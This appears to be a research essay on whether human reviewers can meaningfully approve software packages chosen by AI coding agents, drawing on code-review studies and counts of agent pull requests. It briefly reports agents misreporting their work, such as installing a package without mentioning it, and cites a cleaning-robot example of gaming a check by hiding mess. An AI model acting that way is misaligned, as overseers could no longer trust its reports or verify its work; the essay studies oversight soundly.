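# Oversight when a coding agent chooses software packages its reviewer does not know

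## How a coding agent's choice of package reaches a reviewer

Coding agents, such as the widely used Claude Code and Codex, are AI systems that plan and carry out software changes themselves, using tools like a command line. They write new code and also choose packages, which are existing code written by other people, for a project to rely on. In many projects a person must then approve the change, and that reviewer may know the project well but know nothing about the packages the agent chose.

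### Packages and the files that list them

A package, also called a library, is a reusable unit of software that someone publishes for others to install. When a project needs a package, programmers call the package a dependency. Taking one on saves a project from having to design, write, test and maintain the same code itself, as Russ Cox, who worked on dependency support for the programming language Go, explains in *Our Software Dependency Problem* (2019). Public services called registries host the packages: npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python. A program called a package manager downloads packages from a registry and installs them. (The usual one for JavaScript is also called npm.)

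When programmers had to install each library by hand, only large ones were worth the effort. Package managers made installation almost effortless, so tiny packages became worth sharing too. Cox's example is escape-string-regexp, an eight-line JavaScript package that almost a thousand other npm packages listed as a dependency in January 2019. He worries that the old reasons for trusting software no longer hold. Companies once bought it from known suppliers, often with a support contract, and later relied on free libraries with long-standing reputations. Many of today's small packages have neither a known supplier nor an established reputation, so a project that installs one is running a stranger's code.

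A project lists the packages it needs in a file called a manifest, which is package.json in JavaScript projects and often requirements.txt in Python projects. The packages in the manifest are the project's direct dependencies. Those packages may need others, which may need still others, and all of these are the project's transitive dependencies. People are often unaware of their transitive dependencies. In March 2016 the developer of left-pad, a package with a single eight-line function, deleted it from npm, and builds broke for most users of Node.js, the system that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Cox notes that many popular projects had depended on left-pad only indirectly.

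Packages change over time, so a manifest also lists which versions the project accepts. A version number usually has three parts, as in 5.6.0. By convention, a package's author raises the last part (the patch number) for a bug fix, the middle part (the minor number) for an addition that should not affect existing users, and the first part (the major number) for a change that may break their programs. The author promises this, but the number doesn't guarantee anything about the code. The manifest entry in Copes's *The package-lock.json guide* reads "fastify": "^5.6.0", where fastify is the package and the caret means the project accepts version 5.6.0 or any later version below 6.0.0.

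A range like that leaves open which code an installation will fetch, since the author may publish 5.6.1 tomorrow. According to npm's documentation for *package-lock.json*, the package manager automatically generates a second file, the lock file, which records the exact tree of packages it installed so that colleagues and servers can later install the same tree. Each entry gives a version, the address the package came from and a checksum, a short string computed from the package's contents that would no longer match if someone altered them. The entry also has a flag if the package has an install script, meaning commands that the package can run on a computer during installation.

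### One added line

Suppose a company's invoicing program misreads dates in the international format ISO 8601, in which 5 December 2026 is 2026-12-05. Two of the program's tests fail. (A test is a short piece of code that checks whether the software gives an expected result.) Someone asks a coding agent to fix the date handling.

The agent reads the code, runs the tests and finds the faulty function. It could correct the function, call something built into the programming language, use a package that the project already has, or add a new one. Suppose it adds a new date package. It writes one line into the manifest, with the package's name and a version range, and runs the package manager. The package manager fetches the package, the packages it needs, and any packages those need in turn. If the date package needs two others and one of those needs one more, adding that single line to the manifest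 brings in four packages and adds four entries to the lock file.

The agent then rewrites the faulty function to call the new package and runs the tests again, and they all pass. Finally it opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone can examine before merging it into the project. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes the same general sequence, from a request in ordinary language through writing code, running tests and fixing bugs to preparing the pull request. By this point the new package's code has already run at least once, on whatever machine the agent was using. A reviewer who rejects the pull request can keep the package out of the finished product but can't prevent that first run.

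The reviewer opens the pull request on GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, and goes to the "Files changed" tab. It shows the new line in the manifest and a small edit to the date function. The lock file has also changed, but GitHub does not display changes to large lock files by default. That is a little unfortunate, because npm lists readable changes to the dependency tree as one reason to keep the lock file with the project.

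GitHub's *Reviewing dependency changes in a pull request* describes a view made for dependencies, which a reviewer can also open with a button beside a manifest or lock file. The view lists packages that were added, updated or removed, with any that have published security flaws at the top, but it omits packages that GitHub's software cannot parse. Public projects have this view, while private ones need a paid security product to get it. The table shows what the reviewer of the date repair can learn from each place.

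| What the reviewer may want to know | New line in the manifest | Lock file | GitHub's dependency view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which package, which version | Name and accepted range | Exact version | Version or range |
| What else comes with it | No | Yes, the whole tree | Yes, if opened on the lock file |
| Published security flaws | No | No | Yes, with severity and the version that fixes each |
| Licence | No | Sometimes | If available |
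| Age of the release, number of projects using it | No | No | Yes |
| Whether it has an install script | No | Yes | No |
| Who wrote it | No | No | No |
| What the code does, and what it could do | No | No | No |
| What the agent could have chosen instead | No | No | No |

The last three rows matter most for judging an unknown package, and the reviewer has to leave the pull request to fill them in. A package's code could do more than its documentation describes. In November 2018, people discovered that the latest version of event-stream, an npm package for handling streams of events, contained disguised code for stealing Bitcoin from users of a particular wallet app. As Cox points out, that code accessed parts of the system that have nothing to do with event streams. The alternatives are also hard to recover, because programmers rarely record in any structured form which packages they considered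 and why they rejected them, as Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*. An agent can give reasons in its pull request, but a reviewer who has never used any of the candidates has little to check those reasons against.

### What review is for, and why passing tests do not replace it

In code review, someone who did not write a change examines it before the project accepts it. The reviewer looks for mistakes and decides whether the project should own and maintain the code from then on. When the change adds a dependency, most of the code the reviewer must judge is outside the pull request.

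Cox compares choosing a package to hiring a programmer, which nobody would do without checking references. He suggests reading the package's documentation and some of its code, running its tests, and checking its bug reports to see whether the maintainers fix problems promptly. He would also check how many people maintain it, how many other packages use it, whether it has a history of security problems, and whether its licence is acceptable. Ideally, he would repeat these checks for each transitive dependency.

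Cox's own experience shows what such an inspection can find. In 2006 he and a colleague at Google were building a search engine for source code and needed a library for matching text patterns. The popular choice was PCRE. Google's security team told them that PCRE had a history of serious memory errors, and in a later speed test it ran 70 times slower than the fastest alternative on one basic case. They wrote a replacement. The first warning came from people who already knew the package, but Cox adds that a search of the public vulnerability database would have revealed the same history.

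Few projects could do this for every package, and Cox does not ask them to. He measures the risk of a bad dependency by multiplying the probability of each possible problem by the harm it would do, then adding up the results. The probabilities hardly matter for a weekend hobby project, where the harm would be close to zero, but they matter a good deal for an invoicing system that has to run for years.

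The tests a coding agent has already run can't settle whether its choice of package is sound, because a test checks only the behaviour its author thought to check. Singla and colleagues, who propose a way of scoring agents on their dependency choices, point out that a change can pass every test and still add a library that duplicates something the project has, or break a company's rules about permitted packages. One of their sample tasks closely resembles the invoicing example. An agent must fix failing tests for ISO 8601 dates under a rule that forbids new dependencies. It succeeds if it calls a date parser from dateutil, a package already in the project, and fails if it adds another parsing package or writes its own parser, even though either could make the tests pass.

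Adding a package is sometimes the right answer. In another task from Singla and colleagues, an agent has to verify a cryptographic signature. The good solution uses an approved cryptography package, and home-made code counts as unsafe. Singla and colleagues concede that dependency choices rarely have a single correct answer. The choice depends on the packages already in the project, the project's rules, and the compromises acceptable in it. Someone has to know both this context and something about the package.

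Deliberate harm is even harder for ordinary tests to find, because an attacker can write code that does its advertised job perfectly. The malicious code in event-stream went unnoticed for two and a half months. Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* recounts how, in March 2024, the programmer Andres Freund noticed that ssh, the program that handles remote logins, was using more processor time than it should on his machine. He traced the problem to the latest version of liblzma, a compression library linked into ssh, where someone had planted a back door that routine testing had missed.

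### How much code now arrives this way

More than 40 percent of the pull requests that people and agents opened on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's first draft, up from 17 percent in March. That was about 110 million pull requests. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports these numbers from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). They measure activity, not the quality of the code.

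An outside count, from Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), is lower. It found a visible sign of an agent on 21 percent of a sample of 1,805 recent public pull requests. This is a minimum, because some common ways of merging code remove the agent's mark, and work done inside a code editor often appears under the developer's own name. GitHub can also see private projects, which Amplifying cannot. The two figures therefore conflict less than they seem to, and GitHub's is probably the better guide to the total.

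Dependency changes are a regular part of this work. Singla and colleagues counted 53,277 of them in 33,596 agent-written pull requests to popular projects, and 45 percent were additions. (One pull request can hold many such changes, so the count does not imply that most requests touch a dependency.)

In the samples that researchers have examined, projects accept most of the pull requests that agents send them. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected 9,428 closed pull requests by five agents in popular Python projects, with data up to November 2025, and found that the projects had merged 7,293, or 77 percent. The rate varied by agent, from 90 percent for Codex to 38 percent for Devin. A merge does not imply that a second person reviewed the code. Amplifying checked 268 merged agent pull requests from the summer of 2026, all in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least a modest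 following, and found a human reviewer other than the author on 44 percent of them. The developer who gave the agent its task may have read some of the others carefully, which this method would not detect. Still, many projects already do without an independent reviewer like the one in the invoicing example.

An agent trained on a large share of the world's public code may be able to draw on far more packages than any one programmer has used. The reviewer, if there is one, may therefore have to approve a one-line change that adds a package they cannot judge. If that happens, does approval become a formality, and what would make it a real check again?

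## What it means for a choice to exceed the reviewer's familiarity

A choice is unfamiliar when the reviewer does not know enough to judge it from what the review shows. This depends on the reviewer and the information on their screen, as well as on the package. The date package in the invoicing example could be unfamiliar to one reviewer and routine for a colleague who has used it for years.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work in the summer of 2025. One said that an agent sometimes used a library they knew nothing about, and that they usually had to trust the model. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That developer had read all the code but, by their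 own account, was not a good judge of Go. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 worked for Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, so the interviews show that this happens but not how often.

### Other reasons a review can fail

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. More reviewers or more hours would help with that problem, but in the invoicing example the reviewer has only one new line and a small edit to read. Extra hours would help there only if the reviewer spent them studying the package.

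Code can also be hard in itself. A routine that lets many processes share memory safely may take even a specialist days to review. Most packages are simpler. A date parser, for example, is fairly ordinary code, and a programmer who had used it before might need only a minute to judge whether it suits the project.

The agent may also misreport what it did. Lulla and Zhang (2026) point out in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* that an agent asked to add a login system may install a password package without mentioning it in its reply. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed estimated that the agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong about 10 percent of the time, and said they were always confident. Accurate reporting would solve this, but the reviewer of the date package would still have little to check the agent's reasons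 against.

These problems often occur together. To help separate them, we can imagine giving the same screen and the same ten minutes to a colleague who already knows the package and its field. If the colleague could judge the choice and the reviewer could not, the choice exceeds the reviewer's familiarity.

### What the reviewer may be missing

The most obvious gap is in the reviewer's knowledge of the package itself. A reviewer who understands Python and dates well may never have come across the date parser the agent chose. They don't know how it treats odd inputs or whether its maintainers answer bug reports. An afternoon with the documentation and the bug tracker would probably fill this gap.

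A gap in knowledge of the subject takes much longer to fill. A reviewer who knows no cryptography could read every page about a signature-checking package and still not know whether its method resists forgery. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that files with security flaws tended to have had reviewers with less security experience. This fits the idea that reviewers can miss problems in subjects they don't know, but it is a correlation, and those files may have differed in other ways.

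The reviewer may instead be unfamiliar with the language's ecosystem (its packages, tools and habits), as the Go developer was. Without a sense of what is normal, a reviewer can raise false alarms as well as miss real problems. Depending on an eight-line package is common in npm, but a newcomer might mistake it for a warning sign.

Finally, a reviewer can know the package well but not the alternatives. They may have used the date package for years without realising that the project already contains another parser that would work. Singla and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks for coding agents do not detect such duplication either.

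### Three hard cases

By the test of the better-informed colleague, a compromised version of a famous package has a hidden flaw but is not an unfamiliar choice. In the autumn of 2018, many reviewers would have recognised event-stream and seen nothing odd in the name or version number of its compromised release. An expert on the package would have approved it too, since nobody had yet found the malicious code. Familiarity doesn't protect against such a flaw, and may do some harm if people look less carefully at names they trust.

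An obscure but harmless package counts as an unfamiliar choice because the reviewer cannot tell that it is harmless. Unfamiliar choices are therefore not necessarily bad, and a project could make hundreds of them without trouble. Some also take very little effort to resolve. If a package is only eight lines long, the reviewer can mostly resolve the problem by reading it.

An agent that writes its own code to avoid a dependency can still make a choice that its reviewer struggles to judge. Lulla and Zhang cite a survey by Ong and Vikati, who sent 2,430 open-ended prompts to three versions of Claude Code and found that it built a custom solution in 12 percent of cases. The reviewer then has no unknown package to worry about, because all of the new code is in the pull request, but the other gaps can remain. In an experiment that Lulla and Zhang have planned, an agent builds a web server that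 must interpret the opening line of each request. The agent can import an existing parser, such as h11, or write one from the published rules of the protocol. A reviewer who doesn't know the protocol will struggle to judge the handwritten parser, and one who has never heard of h11 won't know that the agent could have used it. A ban on new packages could therefore replace one unfamiliar choice with another and give the reviewer more code to read.

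### The argument in four premises

The argument that approval becomes a formality has four premises:

1. Coding agents know of more packages than the people who review their work.
2. Agents use that breadth, so projects take on packages that their reviewers do not know.
3. Reviewers cannot judge these packages from what the review shows.
4. Reviewers approve them anyway, so approval stops separating good choices from bad ones.

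If any one of these is false, the argument fails, and each could be true in some projects and false in others.

The easiest premise to believe is that agents know of more packages than their reviewers do, at least across programming as a whole. This is less obvious within a reviewer's own specialism. If agents and working programmers were asked to name and describe suitable packages for tasks in the programmers' field, and the programmers did just as well, that would be evidence against it. An agent can also know of a package but have wrong information about it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) observe in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that language models have memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, along with a good deal that is outdated or debunked. The same could easily be true of what agents know about packages.

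An agent that knows a vast number of packages might still choose the same few popular ones every time, or whatever the project already has. Either habit would refute the claim that agents use their breadth of knowledge. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025), an early count, gives some reason to doubt that claim. Of the 26,760 pull requests it examined, only 1.3 percent added a new dependency. Settling the question would also require knowing which of the added packages the reviewers had already encountered, which the study did not measure.

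The claim that reviewers cannot judge packages they don't know needs to be tested. Researchers could give the same pull requests, some with a deliberately poor choice of package, to reviewers who know the packages and reviewers who don't. If both groups caught the poor choices equally often, the claim would be wrong. It would also be wrong in cases where the facts on the screen, such as a list of published security flaws, were enough to judge the package.

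A reviewer who can't judge a package doesn't have to approve it. They can ask a colleague, ask the agent for a package they know, or refuse. Evidence that reviewers question or reject unfamiliar packages more often than familiar ones would count against the premise that they approve what they can't judge, and evidence that they approve bad choices much less often than good ones would refute it. Refusing everything unfamiliar would keep approval meaningful, but the project would lose any benefit from the agent's wider knowledge.

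Even if all four premises hold, the packages might still be good. A project whose agent chooses well could go for years with empty approvals and come to no harm. The argument is about whether the approval works as a check, which matters when the agent chooses badly.

### Whether reviewers who know the code review it better

Research on ordinary code review is relevant to the claim that reviewers cannot judge what they do not know. Most of it concerns familiarity with a project's own files, which is similar, but not identical, to familiarity with packages.

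Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), studied code review at Microsoft by watching and interviewing 17 developers, classifying 570 review comments, and surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers. Ninety-one percent of the programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82 percent said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more detailed. Some interviewees admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs when reviewing code outside their own.

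The review comments are consistent with these opinions. Finding defects was the most common reason for doing reviews, but only 14 percent of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about simple logic errors. Only five of the 570 comments were about security. Judging a new dependency involves finding defects and suggesting alternative solutions, the purposes of review that programmers ranked first and second when Bacchelli and Bird asked how much understanding each requires.

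*Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), a larger study at Microsoft, measured what reviewers wrote instead of asking them about it. Bosu, Greiler and Bird had seven developers rate comments on their own code, classified another 844 comments by hand, and trained a program to identify useful comments. They ran it on about 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews in five projects. Between 32 and 37 percent of comments were useful when reviewers were looking at a file for the first time, compared with 65 to 71 percent when they had reviewed it before. The improvement levelled off after about five reviews.

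Having edited a file before helped reviewers less consistently. It raised the share of useful review comments from 60 to 71 percent in the Bing search engine project, but only from 62 to 63 percent in the Exchange email project. Whether the reviewer belonged to the author's team made almost no difference. Bosu and colleagues also found that the share of useful comments fell as a change touched more files.

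The doubling for returning reviewers probably overstates the effect of knowledge. The program classified a comment as useful mainly if the code's author then changed code within a line of it, and authors did not count a reviewer's questions as useful. A newcomer who asks sensible questions about an unfamiliar file therefore scores badly. The study also did not measure whether reviewers reached the right decision.

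Other research broadly agrees. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* concludes that software has fewer defects after release when its reviewers know the project and have more reviewing experience. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites earlier work in which Porter and colleagues found that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects a review uncovered. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) cites a survey in which nearly all the developers on Mozilla's core project said that a reviewer's experience affects the quality of a review.

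There is much less evidence on packages themselves. *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018) compared useful and useless comments by how much experience the reviewers who wrote them had with the external libraries in the code. Reviewers who wrote useful comments had more of this experience, but the difference was small (a Cohen's d of 0.18, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect). Experience with the particular file mattered more clearly. This is a reason not to apply the Microsoft figures directly to dependencies. However, the comparison did not cover deciding whether a project should have a library at all, which is harder than commenting on code that calls it.

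The levelling-off after five reviews suggests that reviewers can learn an unfamiliar package, but working through an AI system may slow that learning. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging the code, and on average they did not finish significantly faster. If agents introduce a package and write all the code that uses it, the team may not get to know the package just by having it in the project.

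### Scalable oversight, and a gap in breadth

Scalable oversight is AI safety researchers' term for the general problem of supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully evaluate unaided. The term has covered several different difficulties since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set it out with the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot would learn from how happy its user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training attempt, so the trainers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that signal might do well by hiding the mess under a rug. The user in this example can recognise a clean office and lacks only the time to inspect it.

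*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly, however much time they have. It proposes building up a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier ones. Bowman and colleagues later defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. Their experiment used one task that limited people's knowledge and another that limited their time. In the first, people answered exam questions in specialist subjects they had not studied. In the second, they had five minutes to answer questions about a story that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. In both, they could consult an unreliable AI assistant.

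A reviewer faced with an unknown package is most like the people answering the exam questions. The agent can be a worse programmer than the reviewer and still have come across more packages. If it exceeds only the reviewer's breadth, a colleague, a security specialist or a programmer who has used the package for years can usually check its work, whereas there may be nobody who can check a system that exceeds human skill. The difficulty is getting that person's knowledge to the reviewer in time.

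Review becomes harder when one change draws on several fields, because there may be nobody who knows them all. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the observation that a specialist can often rule out an answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease but have no idea what it is. Similarly, a cryptographer could reject a signature package without being able to name the best one for the project.

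Yin and colleagues show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgments. For each multiple-choice question, they pick one option at random and ask a specialist in that option whether it is correct. When the specialist rules it out, they record whether the system had avoided it. Avoiding a single wrong option is easy, so they correct for that. If there are K options and the system avoids the rejected one in a fraction q of cases, its estimated accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options and a q of 0.9, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent. At that accuracy, an equally precise estimate takes nearly four times as many rejections as full answers. A company could use the method to estimate how often its agent chooses well across many tasks, but a reviewer with one pull request to decide would still need to find the right specialist.

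## Do coding agents choose packages their reviewers do not know?

Coding agents can almost certainly name more packages than their reviewers can, but they appear to use only a small part of them. When free to choose, they tend to pick well-known tools or write the code themselves. It is less clear how often they add packages to real projects, because two counts of much the same pull requests differ by a factor of about eleven. Some of the packages they add must be new to the reviewer, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

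### Knowing of a package and choosing it

Without a direct comparison of what agents and programmers know, the best evidence for the first premise comes from tools that agents mention but do not choose. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Claude Code requests that named no tool, such as "add user authentication", and recorded which tools it picked and which others it mentioned. It never picked Redux, a long-established JavaScript package for managing the data a program is working with, but mentioned it 23 times. In July 2026 a follow-up, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, repeated the requests with newer models. One of them, Fable 5, mentioned the email service SendGrid in 55 percent of its answers about email and picked it in none.

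Both reports come from a company, Amplifying (2026), that sells tool makers measurements of how often agents choose their products and advice on how to get chosen more often. It therefore has a reason to present agents' choices as important, but a less obvious reason to skew the counts towards any particular tool. The Fable report explains how to regenerate every figure from the raw result files.

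When Claude Code picked an existing tool, it usually picked the same few. Ong and Vikati found that GitHub Actions made up 94 percent of its picks for automated building and testing, and Stripe made up 91 percent for payments. Those are services, but the pattern was similar for packages. Zustand, a smaller alternative to Redux, made up 65 percent of the picks in its category, and every pick for Python testing was pytest.

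Even when coding agents keep to a short list of favourite packages, a reviewer may never have used some of them. In one test project, the older Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma to work with the database 79 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 4.6 picked Drizzle every time. Drizzle came out in 2022, three years after Prisma. A reviewer who had learned Prisma could find Drizzle in the manifest just because the project had switched to a newer model.

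Language models also strongly favoured popular packages in earlier tests that did not give them an agent's tools. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks, telling them to use an external library without saying which. Every model's three most common choices were NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, which handle numbers, tables and charts. In up to 45 percent of cases, models used a popular library like NumPy when the reference solution did not.

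Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks, but the reference solutions used only 34, so the tasks may not have called for many more. A separate test, which asked the models to start a new project, shows their habits more clearly. When the project needed a database, all eight models used the package SQLAlchemy in at least 99 percent of their responses. Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best libraries for each project, and the rankings poorly predicted which libraries the models used when they wrote the code. This too suggests that models know of more packages than they use.

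Popular tools may also work better for a model. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that models succeed more often when they write code with mainstream languages and frameworks than with niche ones. An agent whose code fails its tests with an obscure package might well switch to a popular one.

I would not carry these older results straight over to agents, however, because working as an agent can change a model's choices.

 

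Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave models 20 tasks that services from several companies could perform equally well. Some of the models came from makers that own such services or have close ties to a company that does. These models chose the related company's services more often than the other models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points when they answered a single prompt and by up to 39.2 points when they built a ten-file project as agents.

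### Two counts of the same pull requests

Real pull requests are better evidence of whether agents use their broad knowledge of packages. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. It has fuller records for 33,596 of them, from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (a star is roughly a GitHub user's bookmark). Two teams have used these fuller records to study dependencies.

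The 1.3 percent figure in the previous section comes from *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, by Lukas Twist and Jie Zhang. They searched 26,760 of the pull requests for new import statements (the lines of code that bring a library into use) and for packages newly listed in a manifest. Agents added imports in 29.5 percent of these pull requests, and in 21.8 percent they imported at least one external package, meaning one that does not come with the programming language. Only 345 pull requests, the 1.3 percent, added packages to a manifest. They made 2,128 additions in total, or about six each.

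Agents imported 3,988 distinct external packages, which Twist and Zhang contrast with the narrow range in earlier tests of language models. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the count partly reflects the variety of the projects. An import often refers to a package that the project already has, and these pull requests came from 1,832 projects with different dependencies. The packages that agents added are a better measure of what they choose. These were also varied, with 1,119 distinct packages among 2,128 additions, but much of that variety came from a few pull requests that set up whole new projects.

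Twist and Zhang also observe that the additions lean towards testing and other development tools, which they regard as conservative behaviour. A testing tool normally stays out of the finished product, so a bad one can do less harm to the product, although it still runs on developers' machines. The pattern is clear in C#, where the five most frequent additions were all for testing. It is much less clear in Python, which accounts for 58 percent of all additions. Only one of the ten most frequent additions in Python, pytest, is a testing tool.

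Most Python programmers would recognise several of the others, such as requests, NumPy and pandas. But those ten packages make up only about 14 percent of the Python additions. The rest are spread across about 540 packages, where a reviewer is most likely to find an unfamiliar one.

The much larger count comes from *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026), which examined all 33,596 pull requests. About 24,000 (45 percent) of the 53,277 dependency changes mentioned earlier were additions.

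| | Twist and Zhang | Singla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pull requests | 26,760 | 33,596 |
| Coverage | JavaScript and TypeScript, Python, Go, C# | Seven package ecosystems, including those four and Java |
| Files examined | Manifests, without lock files | Manifests |
| Method | Search the added lines for text patterns | Reconstruct each manifest before and after the change, then compare |
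| Additions by agents | 2,128 | About 24,000 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 95 additions, in nine pull requests | 71.8 percent of all changes, by agents and people together |

### Why the counts differ

The wider coverage explains little of the gap, because Twist and Zhang examined about 80 percent as many pull requests from the same collection. Lock files, which can list hundreds of packages, probably don't explain it either, because both teams describe working from manifests. The definitions also look alike, since both teams count a package as an addition when it newly appears in a manifest. If anything, searching the added lines might overcount additions, because a pull request that only changes a package's version also shows the new version as an added line.

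Most of the gap is probably in JavaScript and TypeScript. If the agents' additions followed the same split as the whole sample, about 17,000 of them would be in npm, where Twist and Zhang found 95. Outside npm, the agents' count would be about 6,800, a little over three times Twist and Zhang's 2,033, and some of that difference would come from languages that Twist and Zhang left out.

The figure of 95 is hard to believe in any case. It comes from nine of 7,480 pull requests, in an ecosystem where people commonly add packages, as Twist and Zhang note. Agents imported external packages in 38 percent of the 7,480.

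The layout of package.json might be responsible. Each dependency is just a name and a version in quotation marks, much like some of the file's other entries, and the heading that identifies it as a dependency may fall outside the few lines that a pull request shows. A search that relied on the heading would find the packages in a new manifest but miss many one-line additions to an old one. Twist and Zhang checked 100 sets of changes per language by hand, but they acknowledge that their method may miss cases where the context is incomplete.

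The larger count could be too high for a different reason. If a project moved its manifest to another folder, a before-and-after comparison might record every package in it as removed and then added again. Removals made up 29.5 percent of the agents' changes, which is consistent with this explanation, though agents may also have removed many packages for good reasons. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their software may have misclassified some changes. Both explanations are guesses, but someone could test them by running the two teams' programs on the same few hundred manifests and checking the disagreements by hand.

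A reasonable guess for now is that agents add a package in a few percent of pull requests. Without JavaScript and TypeScript, Twist and Zhang's rate is 1.7 percent, ranging from 0.2 percent in Go to 6.1 percent in C#. The rate for all languages is probably higher, but Singla and colleagues count changes instead of pull requests, so their total doesn't give a better estimate. Even a low rate could involve many reviewers. At 1.3 percent, about 1.4 million of the agent-drafted pull requests that GitHub counted in September 2026 would have added a package.

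The number of dependency changes also depends on the mix of agents in the sample. Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests and Claude Code only 459, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Yet Codex made less than a quarter of the dependency changes that Singla and colleagues counted. That is about 0.6 changes per pull request for Codex and more than three for each of the other four agents. A sample with less work by Codex would probably have contained more dependency changes.

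These agents are also old for the field. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) describes an earlier release of the dataset, which ended on 1 August 2025 and already had 33,078 pull requests from 2,807 popular projects. Nearly all the work in both studies is therefore probably more than a year old. Twist and Zhang suspect that agents avoided new packages partly because they had trouble installing them. Newer agents are better at installing packages, so they may add them more freely.

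### Versions with known security flaws

Singla and colleagues also checked whether agents chose versions with security flaws that were already public when the pull request was opened. Agents chose a known-vulnerable version in 924 of 37,574 cases, or 2.46 percent. People did so in 659 of 40,110 cases, or 1.64 percent.

The agents' vulnerable choices were harder to repair than people's. For 36.8 percent of the agents' vulnerable choices and 12.9 percent of people's, the nearest safe version was a new major version, which may break programs that use the package. This may be because a model's training data contains many examples of older major versions. A fixed version already existed in 87 percent of the agents' cases.

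Across all their dependency changes, agents removed 826 vulnerable versions and introduced 924, a net increase of 98. People removed 1,975 and introduced 659, a net decrease of 1,316.

The comparison does not show that agents choose worse than people would on the same task, because the tasks were not matched. The human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each, while the agents' averaged fewer than two. Some of the human pull requests may have been mainly meant to remove vulnerable packages, which could account for much of the improvement. For this reason, Singla and colleagues use the human figures only as context. One pull request can also contain many versions, so the 924 vulnerable choices were not 924 separate decisions. People did worse than agents on one measure, with 23 percent of the flaws they introduced being critical, compared with 12 percent of the agents'.

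These figures are weak evidence about whether agents choose unfamiliar packages, because a version with a known vulnerability can belong to a well-known package, and GitHub's dependency view would often reveal the flaw. They do suggest that an agent's broad knowledge of packages can be out of date, so it may know the right package but choose the wrong version.

### When agents write the code themselves

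Agents can also write the code themselves instead of choosing a package, and newer models seem to do this more often. In the February study, custom code made up 12 percent of picks, more than any single tool. Amplifying later compared five models on the same requests and found that custom code's share rose from 11 percent for Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4 percent for Fable 5, two model generations later. The share was 20.5 percent for Opus 4.8, whose training data ends at the same time as Fable 5's.

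The change was largest for caching, which means keeping recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute or fetch them again. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did in 57 percent of its picks. For authentication, which covers logging in and proving who a user is, custom code rose from 52 to 64 percent.

OpenAI's Codex also often writes custom code, as Anthropic's Claude Code does. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave both agents the same requests in 12 categories, most of them different from the earlier ones. Claude Code wrote custom code in 33 percent of its picks and Codex in 28 percent. For authorisation, the rules about what each user may do, the shares were 81 percent for Claude Code and 55 percent for Codex. The overall shares are not directly comparable with the 12 percent in February, because agents write custom code much more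 often for some kinds of task than for others.

Code classified as custom in these studies can still depend on new packages. In the Python test project, Ong and Vikati classified all the authentication picks as custom, but the agent's code relied on two packages, passlib and python-jose. The agent had only declined to use an outside login service. Many of the alternatives in Amplifying's categories are services of this kind, so we can't tell from the share of custom code how many packages the agents avoided.

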